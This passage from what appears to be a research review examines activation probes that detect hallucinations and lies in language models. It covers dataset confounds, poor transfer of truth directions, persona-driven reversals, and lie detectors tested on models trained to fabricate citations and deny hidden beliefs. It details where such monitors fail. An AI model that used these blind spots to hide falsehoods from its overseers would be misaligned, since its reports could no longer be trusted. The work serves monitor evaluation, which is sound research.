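Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers from RAGTruth, 153 of which contained hallucinations. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 100 RAGTruth answers, about 31 of them with hallucinations. With so few answers, a method that only guesses will get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95 per cent of the time, and a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.65 could score as low as 0.53.

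The confidence intervals in the paper are narrower than 100 answers would allow, so some of the scores may cover all 500. In that case the range for guessing narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55, and the variance probe's score of 0.78 can't be luck. The probe might still be detecting the task rather than hallucination, since hallucination rates differ greatly between RAGTruth's tasks and the variance of the sampled answers could also differ by task.

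The observer-model probes in *Grounding Probes* scored close to 0.9 on RAGTruth, so activation monitors can do well on this dataset. But those probes had far more training data than the 400 answers available to Hussain and Kantarcioglu. A supervised probe that scores 0.47 has also failed to learn which tasks produce more hallucinations, which suggests a problem with the training or the labels.

The TruthfulQA scores also differ from those in other studies. SAPLMA had an AUROC of only 0.66 on Llama-3.1-8B, while Lee and colleagues report 0.94 for a linear probe on the base version of the same model. How each study split its data may explain part of this difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used one true and one false answer to each of 817 questions and balanced the split by label, not by question, so the true answer to a question could land in the training set and the false one in the test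 set. A probe that has partly memorised the question will then tend to call the false answer true.

Splitting pairs between training and test data would also explain the variance probe's score of 0.27, which is far worse than guessing, because it could reverse the probe's predictions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the score to misconceptions, which a model repeats with little variation. But a trained probe learns from its training data whether low variance goes with errors, so this pattern alone shouldn't reverse its predictions.

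The bias could go the other way in Lee and colleagues' data, which had about five answers per question. Some TruthfulQA answers are near copies of each other, so if one copy was in the training data and another in the test data, memorising answers would have raised the test score.

PARALLAX addresses the right question, but its data can't show how much of the field's progress is an artefact. The HaluEval rerun is a good reason to distrust scores on that dataset. The claim that activation monitors fail on RAGTruth has much weaker support.

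### Which earlier scores are in doubt

The objection about wording applies mainly to tests that use prewritten answers. Tests on text that the monitored model wrote avoid it, but a monitor can still use other shortcuts to score well on them.

| Kind of test | Earlier examples | Shortcut a probe might use |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten true and false answers | Lee and colleagues; Aiersilan; three of the four HalluTracer benchmarks | Differences in wording |
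| Text written to contain invented details | O'Neill and colleagues' news summaries | New information; habits of the model that wrote it |
| The question alone | Bhatnagar and colleagues; Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Topic and difficulty |
| The model's own short answers | Suresh and colleagues; Kossen and colleagues | Type of question; form of the answer |
| The model's own long answers, token by token | Obeso and colleagues | Obscure names; mistakes in the labels |

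Marks and Tegmark's probes had less opportunity to rely on writing style than probes in most tests on prewritten text, because the true and false statements followed the same templates and differed only in the city, number or translation.

Lee and colleagues did check whether their probes relied on one shortcut, answer length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.55 on TruthfulQA, 0.61 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.51 on FaithDial, and removing its effect changed the probes' scores by at most 0.003. (HaluEval-Dialogue is a different part of HaluEval from the question-answering items in PARALLAX.) This rules out length as the main cue, but the probes could still rely on hedging, negation, the amount of specific detail or the choice of words.

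They give four other reasons to think that the signal is genuine, but a difference in wording would pass each of these checks too:

- With shuffled labels, the probes scored 0.5. A probe that reads style would also fail here, because the style no longer matches the labels.
- The pattern was the same in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. All three models read the same answers, so they had access to the same cues.
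- Removing the mean difference reduced detection to guessing, as it would for a linear probe whatever the difference represented.
- Strengthening the direction made Qwen2.5-7B choose fewer true answers on TruthfulQA, and removing it had the opposite effect. But the model was choosing among answers from the same benchmark, so a direction for the style of its false answers could have had the same effect.

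Lee and colleagues acknowledge that only tests on freely written answers could rule out such confounds. The best reason to take the objection seriously is their small test of this kind, in which the direction derived from prewritten answers failed.

### Why a direction fails on another dataset

A direction that measures falsehood in general should work on datasets it wasn't trained on. The directions found in practice often don't, but a general one could still exist.

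Suppose each activation consists of three independent numbers, each with variance 1, and correct answers average (0, 0, 0) in every dataset. Errors average (1, 3, 0) in dataset A and (1, 0, 3) in dataset B. The first number is a weak general signal of error. The second is a strong signal found only in A, and the third is one found only in B. The strong signals could come from the wording of each dataset or from the kind of error it contains.

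The mean difference for A is (1, 3, 0). Used as a probe direction, it has an AUROC of 0.99 on A but only 0.59 on B, where the second number is noise. Its cosine with B's direction is 0.1, so the two look almost unrelated. Yet the first number alone would give an AUROC of 0.76 on both datasets. The datasets share a general signal, but training on A gives more weight to a stronger signal specific to A.

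Lee and colleagues found that directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.85. They take this as evidence that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination. But the two halves also share a style and a format, so the similarity could come from either the type of error or the wording.

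*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three sets of questions (school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA). In small Qwen and Llama models, every pair of directions had a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15, but in a Gemma model the directions partly aligned.

Probes trained on models' own answers can also transfer poorly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on such answers from each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The transferred probes rarely did better than a score based on the model's output probabilities, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways rather than one.

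### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific directions exist side by side. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitions, such as the number of sides a triangle has
- empirical facts, such as the boiling point of water
- logical inferences
- facts within fiction, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
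- descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour.

Probes trained on one of the five types in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well to the other four. But they did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on answers the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They failed similarly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest and the labels counted true statements as lies.

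A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues then looked for directions that work across all the datasets and directions that work on only one. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified every dataset with at least 85 per cent accuracy. After they had removed the shared directions, probes trained on a single dataset still worked well on that dataset but performed close to chance on the rest.

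This shows that a direction can work across many known datasets, but not that it will work on a new one. In the three-number example, the mean difference for A and B combined is (1, 1.5, 1.5), which scores 0.95 on both datasets but 0.62 on a third that has only the general signal. A probe trained on all the datasets can pick up several local signals along with the general one.

A better test leaves the target dataset out of training. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every task except one, and the probes performed substantially worse on the missing task. The activations clustered by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the differences between tasks. They also could not recover a good direction for the missing task by combining the directions from the others.

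Training probes on more varied data may help. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably, while those trained on a single dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on new data. But Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception could evade even a broadly trained monitor.

### Predicting which probes will transfer

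Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer. Activations in their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions without this having much effect on their scores. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

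The weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. It can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. For example, if the probes have weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is −0.8. But if the two dimensions of the data are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83. The weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Near-zero cosines like those that Lee and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues report may therefore make two probes seem to behave more differently than they do.

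The 98 per cent is less remarkable than it sounds, because w_B is a probe trained on the target dataset and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores agree with it will also rank the answers well. Computing w_B also requires labels from the target dataset, and a developer who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly or train a new probe.

A few hundred labelled examples may not be enough to make a probe work well on a new dataset. When Lee and colleagues used 500 labelled examples to adapt probes for Mistral-7B to a new dataset, the average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

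### Controls for a convincing test

To show that a monitor detects factual errors, a test needs several controls:

1. The monitored model should write the answers itself. Labellers should judge those exact answers, and people should check a sample of the labels.
2. A text-only classifier should train on the same answers and labels, without seeing the reference answers. Word counts are a minimum, and a language model that reads the question and answer is a stronger baseline. The useful figure is how much the activations add to it.
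3. A classifier that sees only the question should show how much of the score comes from topic and difficulty, as in Seo and colleagues' study.
4. Output probabilities should be scored on the same answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026) provides a shared set of tools for comparing methods that use sampled answers, output probabilities or activations under one protocol.
5. All answers to the same question should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. At least one whole dataset should stay out of both training and the choice of layer.
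6. AUROC should be reported within each task, and for each model that wrote answers, as well as overall. Otherwise a monitor can gain by recognising a task or a writer with a high error rate.
7. The test set should be large enough for the claim. Measuring an AUROC of 0.80 to within 0.03 takes roughly 400 errors and 400 correct answers, and comparing two similar monitors can take more.

The most useful test for the invented study of night shifts would compare real and invented citations in answers to the same kinds of request. The real citations should include both obscure and famous papers, and the two sets should have similar names, dates and phrasing. A monitor that still ranked the invented citations higher would be using more than their style.

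## Confident errors, assumed roles and lies

Even a monitor that passes all of these controls may be detecting something that only tends to accompany falsehood. This matters most when the model is both wrong and confident. Mistral-7B, for example, gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Suppose it would give the same answer every time. A monitor that usually works could be responding to any of four things, and they lead to different predictions about this error:

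- The monitor may detect a conflict with the truth, as the model has learned it. It would then raise an alarm if the model has 1882 stored somewhere, but not if the model only ever learned 1892.
- If it detects uncertainty, it would stay silent, because the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer.
- It would also stay silent if it detects unfamiliar names, because Milne is famous.
- The monitor may detect whether the model's current role would make the statement. The ordinary assistant gives 1892, so again there would be no alarm.

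The invented night-shift study by "Hartwell and Osei" is easier to catch, because the model is probably uncertain when it generates the citation and has no such study to recognise.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) examines what models learn when they learn to predict their own errors. The researchers trained ten open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict how much probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers trained LoRA adapters together with a linear probe at the end of the network, which gives the system more freedom than an ordinary probe, and tested it on topics left out of training. The untrained models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04), while the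 trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73.

This looks like self-knowledge, but the predictions could be tracking either of two quantities. One is accuracy, the probability the model gives to the correct option. The other is output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, including the correct one. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

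On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were about right on questions the model reliably answered correctly, but far too high on many where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

A respectable overall score can hide this failure. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It is confident and right on 70, confident and wrong on 10, and guesses on the other 20, getting 5 right. A monitor that detects only uncertainty gives the guesses a high score and all the other answers the same low score. Its AUROC is 0.77, yet it gives no warning of the 10 confident errors.

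Yax and colleagues attribute the difference between medicine and arithmetic to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test questions were similar to those used in training, while medical test topics such as ophthalmology were new. Models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when tested on science or medicine. The researchers suggest that the models learned to estimate how concentrated their own answers were, which is useful for any question, and how well they usually did on particular kinds of question, which helps only with similar ones. This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that probes trained on semantic entropy transfer better than probes trained on graded answers.

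When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This is a bad sign for monitoring, which usually relies on middle layers. However, a probe at that depth also has fewer adapted layers beneath it, which may have left less capacity to learn a record of past performance.

Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from its internal state, because it can learn a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one. The argument is strongest when that text contained only the false version. For a popular misconception, such as the belief that bats are blind, the training text probably also included corrections, and the model may have learned both. The experiments don't separate these two cases. They also cover only multiple-choice questions that fairly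 small models answered without written reasoning.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

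They then used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that were active on one group of names but not the other. For unknown names, a direction's separation score is the share of unknown names on which it is active minus the share of known names on which it is active. To find a direction that worked for every type of name, they ranked directions by their lowest score across the four types. A direction that scored 0.9 on films but 0.2 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four types.

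In Gemma 2 2B, the best direction for unknown names was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, on the film title "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Separation improved up to about layer 9 and then levelled off. The directions also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

Steering with these directions changed the model's behavior. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and in one example it also refused a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-name direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in the larger models. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name direction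 disrupts the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name.

This is good evidence that fabrication depends partly on whether the model recognises what it is asked about. But a model can recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. The researchers labelled a name "known" if the model gave two right answers about it, however many other facts it got wrong. A monitor based on this direction would probably miss the wrong date for Milne and raise a false alarm for a real but obscure researcher. Ferrando and colleagues also found separate directions that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers, so a monitor need not rely on familiarity alone.

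A model may also answer despite signs that it shouldn't. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from the model's tendency to decline. A monitor could therefore flag an unanswerable question even when the model answers it.

### Playing a scholar from 1500

A model can also state falsehoods because they fit a role it is playing. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41 to 89 per cent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the role. Linear truth probes also shifted towards "true", so a monitor built on them would be less likely to flag errors just as they became more common.

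Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations to test whether the role changed the answers through them. This reduced the role's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent. For example, if the role had raised a model's rate of calling these beliefs true from 5 to 65 per cent, a 13 per cent reduction in that effect would lower the rate only to 57 per cent. Another probe, at the position of the answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for just 1 to 18 per cent of the role's effect.

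The role therefore seems to change the answer mostly through some other mechanism, and the truth probe's score changes alongside it. A monitor can detect errors from a reliable correlate instead of their cause, but a correlate is more likely to fail when circumstances change. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and a model may represent the same information in other directions or in a nonlinear form, so the experiment doesn't show that models answer without using information about the truth.

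Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller shifts. They used 15 characters, including Darwin and more general types from various periods. For each, they wrote false statements the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and others on the same topics the character would have rejected. They placed a probe at the last token of each statement and rescaled its scores so that false statements in general averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

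They also tested whether the model acted as though the false statements were true. In one test, they presented a false statement as something the model had said, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether the model defended it. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains the model on a written description of a character and on the character's reflections about itself.

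| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The emergent misalignment figure is the rise in probe score on statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The other two figures cover a wider range of statements.

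Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's answers but barely changes what it represents as true. If so, a truth probe could catch errors that come from a role. But after training on in-character answers, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for statements that are true today and the characters would have accepted. With an average this close to 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 would probably miss many of these false beliefs.

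Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. In Llama, the directions from before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. Developers should therefore retest a monitor after fine-tuning the model.

### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

The same direction can give opposite readings at different points in one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations for right and wrong answers to yes-no questions. They measured how well it separated the two with a margin:

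margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(false answer)]

Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the classifier gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1.5. This question adds 3.5 to the margin. A negative margin means that, overall, the classifier rates false answers as more factual than true ones.

The margin became negative after the user said it was "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. The classifier might have learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to its training data, so that it had to find a direction that indicated the truth with or without the instruction.

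Even this improved direction reversed in longer role-plays for answers about the topic of the conversation, though answers to basic science questions stayed on the correct sides. In one role-play, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. Gemma's own accuracy dropped from 78 per cent to zero on the chakra questions, but fell only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

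Several further results suggest that the reversal follows the role the model is playing:

- Scripts that other models had written produced similar reversals when the researchers replayed them to Gemma.
- When the conversation was a debate between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- Science fiction stories, which were clearly fiction, had much less effect.

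The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version. They appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the truth signal became reliable, and persisted through the later layers, so choosing a different layer would not avoid the problem. Checking the monitor on basic facts partway through the conversation would not avoid it either, because those facts still get the right scores. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that directions for character traits also vary with the persona.

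Lampinen and colleagues tested only a small number of conversations, and they didn't establish whether the directions they studied affect the model's answers.

The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are hard to reconcile with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues measured. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether a statement appeared in the user's message or the model's, so that doesn't seem to matter. The choice of token may matter more. Lampinen and colleagues used the activation at "Yes" or "No", where the model is processing the role's verdict, while Sturgeon and colleagues used the end of a statement that contained no verdict. Several turns of acting a part may also have a stronger effect than a system prompt. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a truth direction found in short, neutral prompts will keep its meaning in a long role-play.

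### Models that hide what they know

Lies should be the best case for a monitor that detects knowledge of the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. At the UK AI Security Institute, they tested four lie detectors:

- The Apollo probe learns from unfinished factual statements under honest and deceptive system prompts, much like Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes. It averages its scores over the whole answer.
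- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and uses the activation at the "yes" or "no" that follows.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities of the two replies.
- A second language model judges the transcript, including the written reasoning.

One set of tests used system prompts with pressure, role-play or direct instruction to make models lie about trivia. The tests included only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Some role-play prompts may have made the model adopt the false answer sincerely, in which case it wasn't lying.

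Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked. One kind invented academic citations in answers about AI safety. Another acted as though the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. It translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". To check that a denial was a lie, the researchers kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

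The table gives median scores for the detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is again the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
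| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but it could still rank lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75). Part of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers. A detector that flags 1 per cent of honest answers and 5 per cent of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if a lower threshold would give a better score. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold error in the code behind the original Apollo results. Correcting it lowered recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate from at least 96 per cent to 73 per cent.

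When the researchers used a system prompt to make an ordinary model hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier again had balanced accuracies near chance. Both seem to generalise poorly to this kind of lie, even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline is more likely due to fine-tuning.

The judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Any test of this kind has a similar problem. To include a lie, researchers must first detect it by showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says, so they can't include lies that leave no visible trace.

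The study also provides little evidence on whether detectors can spot the invented citations themselves. The researchers asked the model whether it deliberately fabricates citations and tested whether the detectors could catch its denial. Catching the denial would help someone investigating the model, but it wouldn't show a reader which citations were false. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other methods.

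### Tarski's theorem and ordinary facts

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that a perfect truth probe is logically impossible. It adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. An example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe wrongly scores it as false, and if it is false, the probe must wrongly score it as true. The same problem arises for any probe, linear or not, if the language can describe the probe and its scores.

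Allowing truth scores between 0 and 1 solves only the simplest case. If "This sentence is not true" has a truth score of x, its negation has a score of 1 − x, and the two agree when x is 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" brings the paradox back. Any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so it should have scored 1, and any other score makes it false, so it should have scored 0.

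Jansma also built a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B from 120 labelled sentences. It was right on 94 per cent of 36 ordinary test sentences, but its scores on paradoxical sentences were erratic. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone wasn't the problem.

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every possible sentence, but not one that is right about every sentence that doesn't mention the probe. Those sentences include nearly everything a reader would want to check. Whether Hartwell and Osei published a study in 2011 doesn't depend on a monitor's score, so no contradiction arises. The obstacles to detecting such errors are practical. For example, the model may not have learned the relevant facts, or the probe's direction may not keep its meaning in new contexts.

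### What each kind of monitor misses

What a monitor misses depends on what it detects. The table includes the record of past performance that Yax and colleagues' models seem to have learned.

| What the monitor detects | Errors it misses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with what the model has learned | False claims that the model learned as true | A wrong date repeated throughout the training text |
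| Uncertainty | Errors and lies that the model would repeat every time | Milne's birth year, always given as 1892 |
| Unfamiliar names | False claims about well-known people and things | "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" |
| Past performance on similar questions | Confident errors on new kinds of question | A medical error, after training only on arithmetic |
| What the current role would assert | Falsehoods that suit the role | A scholar from 1500 putting the Earth at the centre of the universe |

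Combining these signals would cover some of the gaps. The monitor could still flag a confident mistake about Milne if it had learned that the model often gets authors' birth years wrong. But none of the five signals would catch a false claim that the model learned firmly, about a familiar subject, in its usual role and on a new kind of question, so catching that error requires an outside source.

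## Using the signal to abstain, steer or train

A monitor that misses some kinds of error can still be worth running if its warnings lead to useful action. A reader could look up the flagged detail, the system could withhold the answer, or a developer could use the monitor's direction to change what the model writes. How well the first two options work depends on the threshold for flagging.

### How many alarms are right

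The best monitor that Obeso and colleagues built for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72 per cent of the false entities in long answers at a 10 per cent false-positive rate. If it checks 1,000 named entities and 100 are false, it flags 72 of the false ones and 90 of the 900 true ones, so 44 per cent of its 162 alarms are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are false, it flags about 14 of them and 98 true ones, so about 13 per cent of its alarms are correct.

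For recall r, false-positive rate f and a share q of false entities,

share of alarms that are right = rq / [rq + f(1 − q)]

At these rates, most alarms are right only if more than 12 per cent of the entities are false. Someone who looks up every flagged entity would check about two for each error found in the first case, and about eight in the second. The same monitor therefore requires more checking per error found as the underlying model gets more accurate.

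The formula also shows why precision is a poor way to compare monitors across models. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes on medical questions and set each threshold to catch half of the wrong answers. Precision was 76 per cent for Meditron-7B and 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper ranks Meditron's probe among the best on this measure. But Meditron got 56 per cent of the questions wrong, and Llama only 21 per cent. These figures imply that Meditron's probe flagged about 19 per cent of the correct answers and Llama's about 9 per cent, so Llama's was the better detector.

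### Withholding the answer

Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stops and replies "I don't know" as soon as the monitor's score for any token passes a threshold. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using a monitor with adapters trained to leave the model's output nearly unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions that Llama-3.3-70B attempted fell from 76.1 to 19.1 per cent, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 27.9 to 50.4 per cent.

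The cost is easier to see as a number of answers. The table converts their percentages into answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right, no monitor | Right, with monitor | Wrong, no monitor | Wrong, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

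For Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor withheld 83 per cent of the wrong answers and 55 per cent of the right ones. Withholding the same number at random would have left 53 right answers and 138 wrong ones, so the monitor did much better than chance. It withheld 116 right answers and 454 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true of medical advice. Obeso and colleagues nevertheless consider the loss of right answers too large for ordinary use, where people expect answers to be helpful as well as accurate.

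Losing 55 per cent of the right answers is surprising, because on trivia a similar monitor for this model caught 95 per cent of errors while flagging only 10 per cent of correct answers. But the trivia test was easier. It included only questions that the model had answered either correctly or wrongly in all five attempts, which left out those it gets right only some of the time. It also scored only the answer itself, while the abstaining system stops if any token in the reply scores too high. The abstention test didn't compare the monitor with a threshold on entropy, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit required activations.

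A developer could instead train the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model trained this way with systems that generate an answer and withhold it if its confidence score falls below a threshold. When two systems answer the same share of questions, one can make fewer errors only by producing fewer wrong answers in the first place or by choosing better which ones to withhold. The trained model's advantage in choosing what to withhold shrank as the confidence scores improved, and with the best score it disappeared on average. The rest of its advantage came from producing fewer wrong answers. An operator can also change the threshold without retraining anything.

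Confident errors are hard to turn into abstentions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that steering affected them only at strengths where the model also started to abstain on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. A system that needs to catch confident errors may therefore lose many correct answers too.

### Steering that corrected no errors

An abstaining system doesn't give the user the right answer. If the monitor's direction controlled whether the model was accurate, a system could push the activations toward accuracy and get a correct answer instead of a refusal. Roy and colleagues tested this with 500 trivia questions in seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

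They computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers at the layer where their probe worked best. They added this direction to the activation at the answer onset, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations, and let the model continue. No wrong answers became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. The result was the same when they steered the final layer instead, and when the models chose their words partly at random.

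The result of zero corrections is somewhat suspicious, because each model had between about 180 and 450 wrong answers and random sampling alone should turn a few of them into right ones. A technical fault that stopped the steering from reaching the model would also produce zero. A comparison with random directions, or a count of how many answers changed at all, would have helped to rule this out.

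Roy and colleagues suggest two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without helping to cause them, or a single intervention at one token and one layer may be too crude. Under their strict standard for success, a model that switched from a wrong date to "I don't know" would count as uncorrected, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether steering can make a model more cautious. Greater caution may also explain the gains from persona-vector routing.

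### Output confidence and the signal at answer onset

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with output confidence, the length-adjusted probability of the answer. The table gives AUROCs. The first probe column uses the best-performing of the first five positions, counting the answer onset as the first.

| Model | Probe, best position | Output confidence | Difference | Probe, answer onset | Probe, four tokens later |
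|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 | 0.619 | 0.633 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 | 0.481 | 0.551 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 | 0.631 | 0.647 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 | 0.658 | 0.592 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 | 0.630 | 0.601 |

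Confidence beat the probe in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. The paper's text gives larger gaps for the two biggest models, 0.157 and 0.087, but these don't match its table of results. The probes were probably weaker than they could have been, because they used only 500 examples and a compression step that keeps the directions of greatest variance.

Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is timing, because in some of the larger models the signal seemed to peak at the answer onset and then fade. In Pythia-1.4B, AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.580 over the next four tokens. But in every model, the probe's score at its best token position is 0.04 to 0.10 higher than its score at the onset. Either the signal peaked between the onset and the fourth token after it, or the two sets of scores come from different layers, and both explanations make the early peak doubtful.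 None of the drops is statistically significant after a correction for testing seven models, which raises the p-value for Pythia-1.4B from 0.012 to 0.084.

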